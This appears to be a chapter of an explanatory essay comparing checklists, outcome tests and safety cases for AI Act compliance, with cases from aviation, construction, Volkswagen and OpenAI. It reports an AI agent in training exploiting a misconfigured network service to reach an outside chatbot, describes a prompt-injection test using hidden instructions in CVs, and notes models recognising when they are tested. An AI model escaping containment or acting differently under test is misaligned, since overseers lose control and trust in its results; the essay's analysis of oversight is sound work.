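Even classification can go wrong. One checker treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot-based checker classified the same system differently when run on different language models. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer after the user objected, so a company could keep arguing until it got the category it wanted. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent.

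Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases, including software for screening CVs, through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. They found 220 sentences with words such as "must", "should" or "need", of which 168 gave no instruction that a user could carry out. For example, one report on a shop's chatbot told the user to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 but didn't explain how.

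That count is a harsh test for tools that mainly offer to classify a system. If naming a duty counts as useful direction, only 15% of the sentences fail. A more basic problem is that only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that determined the user's role, such as provider or deployer, so some users could receive a list of someone else's duties.

Researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus have built a tool that goes beyond classification. It reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire, identifies specific gaps and suggests repairs (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, *ComplianceAtlas*, 2026). In a test on 41 answers about nine AI systems, it scored 0.83 on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

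The tool got every case right when checking how long companies keep their logs, because it only had to compare the stated period with the Act's six-month minimum. But it doesn't check the logs themselves, so a company that writes "twelve months" would pass even if its server deleted the logs after thirty days.

### A release check, step by step

Automated tests connected to the software can avoid that problem. Many developers already use a release pipeline, which tests each new version and can block its release if a test fails. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) contains 43 such tests for AI systems that generate text, based mainly on the Act's high-risk requirements.

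Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which a pipeline can't test without a number. One of the checks uses this formula for the minimum pass rate:

M = the larger of F and B − d

B is the rate the provider claims in its technical documentation, and d is the largest drop from B that the provider will tolerate. F is a minimum taken from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists.

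Suppose the hiring company worries that applicants will hide instructions in their CVs, such as white text telling the language model to write a glowing summary. Its engineers prepare 200 CVs with hidden instructions. The company claims in its documentation that the model ignores 95% of such instructions. It tolerates a drop of five percentage points, and the floor is 85%, so the minimum is 90%. A new version ignores the instructions in 184 of the 200 CVs, or 92%, so it passes.

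This check tests the system itself. If a supplier's update made the model easier to fool, the check could stop the release even if no document mentioned the problem. It also confirms that nobody has set the minimum below the floor.

The pipeline records the source of each figure but can't check whether the figure is sensible. If the company tolerated a drop of only two points, the minimum would be 93% and the same version would fail. People must choose the tolerance and the floor, write the attacks and decide whether the system is high-risk. If the engineers overlook a trick that applicants use, the software will pass without being tested against it.

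Paul and Nandy want companies to state these judgements openly, so that an assessor can challenge the tolerance or the floor. They don't claim to remove the judgements. Stating them openly is clearly better than the hiring company's bare "86%", but an assessor still needs some basis for deciding that two points would have been better than five.

Other checks in the set test less. One confirms only that the underlying model's supplier has published a machine-readable summary of the model's training data. The summary could be vague or wrong and still pass. The seven checks on human oversight test, for example, whether the system waits for approval before an irreversible action and whether there are enough reviewers for the queue, but none measures how many errors the reviewers catch.

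One check detects when a risk assessment may be out of date because the documents that a chatbot consults have changed. In one of Paul and Nandy's two case studies, a company had repeatedly rebuilt its advisory chatbot's document collection without reassessing the risk. Over six weeks, the share of answers containing invented information rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The check flagged the first rebuild, but it would also flag a change as small as a corrected typo, so someone still has to find out whether the answers have got worse.

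Across the two case studies, the pipeline found the same 12 problems as a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. For the chatbot, the pipeline took 18 hours, including 14 hours for people to review the failures, while the manual audit took 72. The results are promising but cover only two systems. Paul and Nandy do not report whether the companies fixed the problems, so the study shows that automated checks can find faults but not that the products improved.

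Much of the Act is difficult to test this way. A wider catalogue, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), lists 66 ways to verify that a system meets the requirements. It classes only 13 as tests, which measure how a system behaves or performs. The other 53 are checks of processes, documents and safeguards. They include all seven for human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time.

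The catalogue's example is a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The researchers organised evidence about the system without intervening in its development, so they were not trying to improve the design.

### What companies are doing now

Few companies seem to use automated checks for the Act yet. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), by Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, draws on interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 people who work on AI projects. It is about requirements engineering, the part of software development that turns what people need or the law requires into statements that a team can build from and test against.

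Fourteen of the 15 participants considered the Act important for their organisation or projects. Only one said their organisation had fully implemented and was monitoring its internal requirements. Six described reviews that relied on checklists, tables or wikis, and none used automated evidence collection or checks in a release pipeline. Seven spent less than ten hours a month matching legal duties to their projects and checking them.

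When asked about the risks of non-compliance, 12 respondents chose legal liability and 10 chose damage to their organisation's reputation. These concerns could lead a company to improve a system's safety or only its documentation. One respondent's main difficulty was finding time for the Act while meeting daily delivery deadlines. Lai and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, which probably attracted people interested in the subject, so other companies may be less prepared.

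*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) tries to fit the Act into the routines of agile teams, which build software in cycles of two or three weeks. It proposes 12 items that a team could add to its existing meetings and working agreements. Eleven practitioners, many of them coaches and managers, rated each item from one to five for clarity, relevance and feasibility.

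The practitioners rated regular human review of AI outputs as most feasible, with a median score of five. Two items scored only three: documenting how AI had influenced the team's work, and discussing regulatory changes at meetings where the team looks back on its last cycle. Practitioners at the start-up also preferred human oversight to documentation. Both groups preferred duties that resembled work they already did.

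A review that is easy to schedule may still miss errors, as happened in the European Commission's experiment when professionals followed a discriminatory AI. Schrader and colleagues warn that teams without training in AI's limitations could produce "formally compliant but substantively hollow review records".

The practitioners were judging a proposal, so their scores don't show what would happen once a team adopted it. An earlier study by Neumann and colleagues, which Schrader and colleagues cite, found that regulatory pressure in three German organisations led to policies on generative AI that employees then bypassed to keep up their pace. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Schrader and colleagues recommend handling compliance in existing meetings, because practitioners told them that separate compliance meetings are the first to be dropped when a deadline approaches.

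### Did writing the documents change a design?

Writing documentation could improve a system by making someone notice a weakness. An engineer who has to describe a dataset might discover that it contains only English CVs and look for CVs in other languages. But this can't happen if the document leaves out the data's origins and limits, as many public documents do.

Developers often publish a model card, a short description of a model's design, performance and intended uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, the metrics used to evaluate it and the computing power it needs. Over 80% contained nothing on interpretability, or how a person might understand why the model produces a given output.

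*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found a similar pattern in machine-readable inventories of a model's components, data and licences. The researchers generated the inventories from what developers had published. Every required field was present, so all the inventories would have passed a software check of those fields alone, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often thin or missing.

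Dataset documentation is also sparse. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 descriptions of popular datasets. Only 3.5% described the source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations, although Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine both.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also searched Hugging Face for mentions of the AI Act itself. The search covered more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, along with users' discussions and developers' notes on changes. It ran to September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They found just over 1,500 relevant mentions. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible, often the person using the model, and rarely explained how anyone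 had complied.

The low number is weak evidence that developers ignore the Act. Many uploads are probably experiments with few duties under the Act, and a developer can change a model because of the Act without mentioning it. The content of the statements is stronger evidence, because a developer can write a sentence passing responsibility to users without doing any work on the model.

The largest developers publish more than most, but the amount varies widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power used in training, and about the use and effects of their models after release.

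The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed many of the items and added new companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they published more about topics such as their usage policies, though they may already have been more open before they signed.

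The index has changed how companies report on their models. Wan and colleagues write that, for the 2024 edition, companies prepared standard reports, set up internal processes for them and published new information on an average of 16.6 items each. The index doesn't measure whether a company changed a model after having to describe it, and a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model.

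None of these studies compares teams that wrote such documents with similar teams that didn't, so they can't rule out that documentation sometimes leads to better designs. The start-up came closest to an example when its team, while checking whether users knew they were dealing with AI, discussed putting the same icon on every AI feature. The team recorded this as a possible improvement, since the law didn't require it, and left the product as it was.

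## Would outcome tests and safety cases lose less?

Some reformers would stop giving companies credit for documents like the start-up's screenshots. A regulator could instead set the result companies must achieve and penalise those that miss it. Or it could require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The strongest argument for outcome tests and safety cases is that a company would have to show why its measures reduce risk in its own setting. The seller of the applicant-ranking software can now cite the same override button and training record for every customer. Under an outcome rule, neither would count if suitable applicants kept losing out. The seller could also try measures no committee had listed, such as hiding the ranking until recruiters have formed a view. In a safety case, it would have to explain why a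 recruiter with four hundred applications to review by Friday would use the button.

### What an outcome rule needs

An outcome rule, which Coglianese and Lazer would call performance-based, needs a measurable harm, a test that resembles real use, and someone who will be held responsible if the result is bad.

The outcomes of hiring software are hard to measure, although employers could find out more than they do about the people they reject. In the earlier example, the software with the strict cut-off rejected 740 of 1,000 applicants, including 90 who were suitable. An employer that interviewed 50 of the 740 at random would expect to find about six suitable people. That would reveal a serious problem, but 50 extra interviews are expensive, and six people are too few to compare one group with another.

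New Zealand's building code failed on testing and liability. From the early 1990s, it required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but let builders decide how. Builders put up fashionable houses with flat roofs and no eaves. They fixed plaster-like cladding straight to the timber frame, so water that got behind it could not drain away. Many of the frames were untreated and rotted. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

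A leak is easy to measure once it has happened, but an inspector could not tell whether a new house's walls would stay dry for decades. By the time owners found the rot, many developers had wound up their companies, and the local councils that had approved the houses paid a large share. Peter May, a political scientist who studied the episode, blamed weak accountability more than the idea of performance rules. The approved methods were also at fault, because a revised standard had allowed the untreated timber. New Zealand later licensed its builders and made the approved methods more specific, for example by calling for a drained gap behind riskier cladding.

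Volkswagen had a numerical emissions limit to meet and could afford to pay for breaking it, but the test could be gamed. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen fitted the software to about 11 million cars, an extreme case of Goodhart's law. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose it by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the European Union has phased in road tests since 2017.

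The numerical limit did help once there was evidence, because nobody had to argue about what "clean" meant. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

AI models now often recognise when they are being tested, according to the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes test results weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

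Outcome rules also take effect only after harm has occurred. A court can compensate an applicant or a homeowner, but OpenAI's safety framework covers harms such as thousands of deaths, and a regulator cannot wait for those to happen before acting.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases are common where a single accident can kill many people. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Sujan et al. (2016) describe them as an accepted way for operators to show that they manage risks with discipline. The British Ministry of Defence regards them as best practice in its guidance, partly because they are built around a risk assessment.

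A safety case has three parts: a claim about what is safe, where and for what use; evidence, made up of test results, records and analysis; and an argument for why that evidence supports that claim. A checklist usually lacks the argument. The table applies this structure to the hiring software, again with invented figures.

| Part | What the employer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | In our company, the software and recruiters together turn away no more than 20% of suitable applicants, which is the recruiters' own rate without the software |
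| Argument | The software alone turns away 30%, so recruiters must rescue at least a third of the suitable people it rejects |
| Evidence | We planted 60 suitable applications that the software had rejected in the recruiters' normal workload, and they rescued 27, or 45% |

At that rate, the software and recruiters together reject 16.5% of suitable applicants (30% × 0.55), so the claim holds. The margin is thin because, with only 60 planted applications, the true rescue rate could plausibly be as low as one third.

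The argument sets a pass mark for human oversight, which AESIA's forced-error exercise lacked. The mark also changes with the system. If an update made the software reject 40% of suitable applicants, recruiters would have to reinstate half of them, and last year's rate of 45% would no longer be enough. Another employer would need its own figure, because its recruiters might have twice the workload.

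A good critic would then ask about applicants with foreign qualifications. The software rejects half of the suitable ones. If recruiters rescue 45% of those rejected, the company still loses 27.5% of the suitable applicants in this group, so the claim is false for them even though it is true on average. Recruiters would have to rescue 60% to meet the limit for this group.

The 20% limit is still the employer's own choice, but a regulator or a works council can see it and dispute it.

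### The aircraft with a safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an official review, published in 2009.

Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had been useless. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes his conclusion that it took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his criticism that BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that matched the accident was in both groups.

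In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained to nuclear engineers how this could happen. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Nobody dealt with the lack of a fire suppression system where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

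Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. The complaints were that outside consultants wrote the cases, companies designed them to satisfy the regulations rather than to address the hazards, and auditors checked the paperwork without asking whether the case itself was adequate.

Part of the problem is the method itself, because whoever writes a safety case sets out to prove that something is safe and looks for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended the name "Risk Case". He wanted each aircraft to have a single short case for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. He wanted the armed forces to write it themselves, with a major role for maintainers and operators, and with effort in proportion to the risk. Its purpose would be to give reasonable confirmation that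 risks were as low as reasonably practicable, a more modest claim than that the aircraft is safe.

The government kept the old name because people knew it, and adopted his principles. The MAA External Audit Panel later checked progress at the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator set up after the review. In *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the panel counted the recommendation to set requirements for short, lifelong cases as completed because the new regulations contained those requirements. It did not examine in detail whether anyone had shortened the cases. The audit repeated the problem the reform was meant to end, by accepting a written requirement in place of evidence that it had worked. The MAA's manual, *MASSC*, does at least have a chapter on the Nimrod case and other common traps.

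Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", but Sujan et al. cite studies that found little evidence of how well they work as a tool for regulators. Support for them therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured results, and the same reasoning would have applied to the Nimrod's safety case.

### How AI developers use them

Several AI companies have taken up the idea. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published a report the same year arguing that one of its models posed very little risk of sabotage.

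The guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 go further by applying the method to training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the guidelines in detail. Several of them address faults that Haddon-Cave found.

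| Fault in the Nimrod case or others like it | OpenAI's guideline |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged the assumption of safety | Another employee writes a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it |
| Officials signed the case off in a presentation | Each senior reviewer, such as the head of safety or the chief scientist, can veto the run |
| The case sat on a shelf | If a new flaw undermines the case, a prepared plan pauses all affected training |
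| Auditors checked only the process | Auditors get enough access to verify the content |

The veto is stronger than any power OpenAI gave its Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend against a release. But the reviewers and the dissenter all work for a company that wants the training to continue. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them.

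In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI will stop training or withhold the release.

A safety case has to allow for failures like one in September, when an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. A safety case that relied only on keeping models off the internet would have failed. One that also relied on monitoring would have partly held, although two and a half hours is a long time for a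 model to remain uncontained.

OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is good evidence that a stop order works, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give one, which may have caused much of the delay in September. OpenAI has removed the need for that decision in one kind of failure, because the job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

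Outside assessors could provide some of the missing independence. The embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November have protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Their value will depend on what happens when an assessor thinks a safety case is wrong and OpenAI wants to go ahead.

### Repairs that keep the checklist

Checklists are not going away, and most of their faults have some remedy short of replacing them.

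Writing the purpose beside each item addresses substitution and loss of context. If the engineer's ticket had read "add an override button so that recruiters can rescue suitable people whom the software ranks too low", the engineer might have asked whether recruiters ever see those people. There is little evidence that stating the purpose works by itself. The web accessibility guidelines already tie every criterion to a principle, and most home pages still fail. The MAA rewrote its rules to separate requirements from acceptable ways of meeting them, and users told the audit panel that the new version was more concise and easier to navigate. That feedback is encouraging, but it doesn't measure safety.

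An expiry date helps with outdated items, because each item lapses unless someone gives a current reason to keep it. With a three-year limit, the card industry would have had to reconsider its 90-day password rule by mid-2020, but it left the rule unchanged until 2024. However, people can renew an item as carelessly as they tick it. In the 1970s, many American states passed laws that closed government agencies unless legislators renewed them. Several states later dropped these laws because the reviews took so much work.

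Sampling real use has the best evidence behind it, and it addresses the problem of accepting proof in place of effect. Observers in British operating rooms found a gap between reported and actual use of the surgical checklist. In Gujarat, a set of reforms that included repeat measurements made pollution auditors far more honest. The hiring company's customers would sample by planting applications every quarter, as in the safety case above, and recording how many the recruiters rescue.

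Testing with affected people helps find what a checklist leaves out. The study of blind web users found that half of their problems were not clearly covered by any criterion, so their sessions could have supplied new checklist items. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller example, in which a bank in Luxembourg wanted to check its customer chatbot for bias. The testers began with seven categories of customer, such as country of origin. Work with the customer service team raised this to eleven, and the team sketched more than 100 test questions in three languages.

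The chatbot gave no openly discriminatory answers, but its safety filter refused some requests associated with certain communities while allowing equivalent requests from others. Nobody had designed the tests to look for this. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot as a result, whereas most of the AI Act work described so far led to no planned product change. However, the bank's staff stood in for its customers, who might have added a twelfth category.

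Publishing failures also addresses omission, because other companies can add items they had missed. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication, and that METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the Hugging Face breach. Publication alone may not change much. The MAA had a system for reporting air safety incidents, but its team had been too busy with other work to make full use of what it collected. Voluntary publication also favours companies with little to hide, as New York's hiring audits suggested.

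Feeding assessment results back into the standard addresses both what it leaves out and what becomes outdated. Under MARLA (map, assess, report, learn and adapt), a company turns a duty into tests, runs them, and reports what it found, including where the tests worked badly. Authorities collect these reports and use them to revise their guidance, and eventually the standard or the law.

Buscemi and colleagues tried part of this with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent uses a checklist to prepare data protection impact assessments. The company took part in a pilot *regulatory sandbox*, an arrangement for testing a product under an authority's supervision. The agent performed differently in English, Italian and French, and users could at first manipulate it. Covenance added safeguards and promised to test every language it would support. The start-up had to pay for the computing,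 which limited the number of tests, so evidence from sandboxes could reflect what richer companies can afford to examine.

Neither pilot reached the last step, in which a lesson changes a European rule. Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the EU's AI Office, say the pilots do not show that the method improved the outcome. The bank's discovery stayed inside the bank, since formal reporting under the AI Act is mainly for serious incidents. Timing is another obstacle, because a company can change its tests in weeks while changing a standard takes years. Buscemi and colleagues also cite Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms improved regulation more widely.

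### Comparing the three

| | Checklist | Outcome test | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per item, but long lists can occupy a team for months | Low where an instrument can measure the harm, high where someone must follow people over time | High, because each system and setting needs its own argument |
| Skill needed | Little to complete, more to write well | Most of it goes into designing the test | A lot, from both the author and the critic |
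| Ease of gaming | Easy, by producing the evidence without the effect | Easy if the company or its system can recognise the test, hard if inspectors sample real use | Easy if nobody reads closely, harder with an informed critic |
| Ease of enforcement | Easy to prove a missing item, hard to punish a useless one | Easy once someone has measured the harm and the responsible company still exists | Hard, because the regulator must show that an argument is weak |

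Cost varies with how thoroughly people do the work, and a high price doesn't guarantee quality. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million. It also says the first one took resources away from managing safety, so an expensive safety case can do harm before anybody relies on it.

The scarcest resource for safety cases is probably people who can find flaws in someone else's argument. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a guide, based partly on the Nimrod Review, to checking how operators produce safety cases. It oversees a few dozen licensed sites, so its staff can get to know each one. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a regulator with enough specialists could read their safety cases just as closely.

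Hiring software is different, because thousands of employers use it and New York's enforcement agency admitted that it lacked expertise in AI. If every employer had to submit a safety case, most would buy a template or have a language model write the case, and the agency could not read them all. A short checklist and a small yearly sample of real hiring decisions would probably protect applicants better than a long safety case that nobody challenges.
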